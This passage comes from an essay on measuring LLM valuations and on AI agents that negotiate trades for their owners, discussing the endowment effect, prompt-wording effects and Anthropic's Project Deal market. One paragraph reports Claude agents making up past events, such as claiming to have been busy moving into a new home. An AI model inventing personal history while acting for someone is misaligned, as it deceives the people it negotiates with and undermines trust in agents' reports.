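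The models followed instructions about what to value more closely in some games than in others. When the prompt told them to care only about the environment, their average estimated weight on the environment was 0.985 in a game about avoiding a collective loss but 0.423 in a game about a shared resource. A designer who tells an agent how much its owner values a mug should check the agent's trades, since the agent may repeat the valuation accurately without acting on it.

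The equivalent test for the endowment effect would estimate λ from a model's buying and selling prices, then check whether that λ predicts which swaps the model accepts. If it does not, λ describes little more than the model's answers to price questions.

### Wording, imitation and ownership without a past

Wording can affect the results even when a test is based on choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what models would pay for particular features from their choices between options. The estimates varied widely when the prompts were paraphrased, and describing features in positive terms had a striking effect. Smaller models often chose according to the order of the options. The mug experiment is vulnerable to wording effects because it used three wordings of the selling question but only one of the buying question.

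Rewording an auction's rules can also change how newer models bid. Zhu and colleagues restated the second-price rule, without changing it, by telling bidders that the highest rival bid would set their "price to win". GPT-5 was unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 5, which had been bidding its exact value, now missed it by $8.70 on average. In many of its plans, it had correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction instead.

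Imitation is harder to rule out than wording as an explanation for a model's human-like answers. Mug experiments and Kahneman and Tversky's questions appear in textbooks and many articles, so a model may give the human answer because it has seen it. Using unfamiliar goods and newly written scenarios would help with this, but not with the more general kind of copying that Yechiam and Tarabeih found, where a description of how people behaved was enough to change a model's choices.

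The prompt "you have just been given this item" also leaves out much of what seems to matter to human owners. In the experiments with people, reluctance to trade varied with whether they held the object, whether they expected to keep it and how long they had owned it. If a model's weights don't change between sessions, its only record of having owned the mug is in its prompt or stored notes. If two sessions contain the same record of a year's ownership, one true and the other invented, the model cannot distinguish them.

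There is little support for the enlarged-outcome specification in the resemblance between a fixed program that takes a history as input and a fixed function over histories, because some such function fits any agent's choices. The resemblance does suggest a practical experiment in which one agent uses a tool through weeks of real tasks and keeps a log, while another receives the same log without having done the work. If both agents asked the same price for the tool, and further training or the agent's own notes made no difference, a designer could specify the valuation from the log alone.

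### Agents that trade their owners' belongings

When an agent acts for someone else, the owner's valuation matters more than the model's. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market that Anthropic ran among its staff in December 2025, in which Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers, including minimum prices, became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

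In the run that counted, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The market didn't assign goods at random, so its results can't show whether owners asked more than they would have paid. The participants had also chosen things they were ready to part with, so they may have felt little loss in selling them, like trading-card dealers. The results might have been quite different for belongings they meant to keep.

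Any attachment the owners had would have shown up in the prices they stated. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, which were about $26 above other people's. The aggressive style itself had no significant effect. If the mug owner tells an agent to accept no less than $10 and the best offer is $8, an agent that treats the owner's attachment as a bias would value the mug at $5 and take the money. Anthropic's approach of passing on the minimum as an instruction leaves the decision with the owner, but loses a sale that the owner might not have regretted.

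If an agent is not given a price, it must supply its own, and models differ widely in the prices they supply. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much compensation they would accept for various inconveniences. For a painful stimulus at half the level a person can tolerate, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at between €1 and €5. GPT-4o did not accept until the offer reached almost €150, and Mixtral refused every amount offered.

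Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other preferred the results of their Haiku run. Participants' satisfaction afterwards is therefore a weak check on whether an agent has served their valuations.

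Some of the Claude agents made up past events. One, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. Another agent, whose owner had let it buy a gift for itself, bought 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic keeps in its office on Claude's behalf. A later session of Claude would not know that it owned the balls unless someone told it.

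In the plainest failure, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic notes that the purchase matched his taste uncannily well, but that a person probably wouldn't have made it. The interviews were short and asked what people wanted to sell and buy, so the agent could easily have had no record of the first snowboard. A list of what he owned and a utility function that valued a second snowboard less than the first would have been enough to avoid the purchase, without loss aversion or a reference point.
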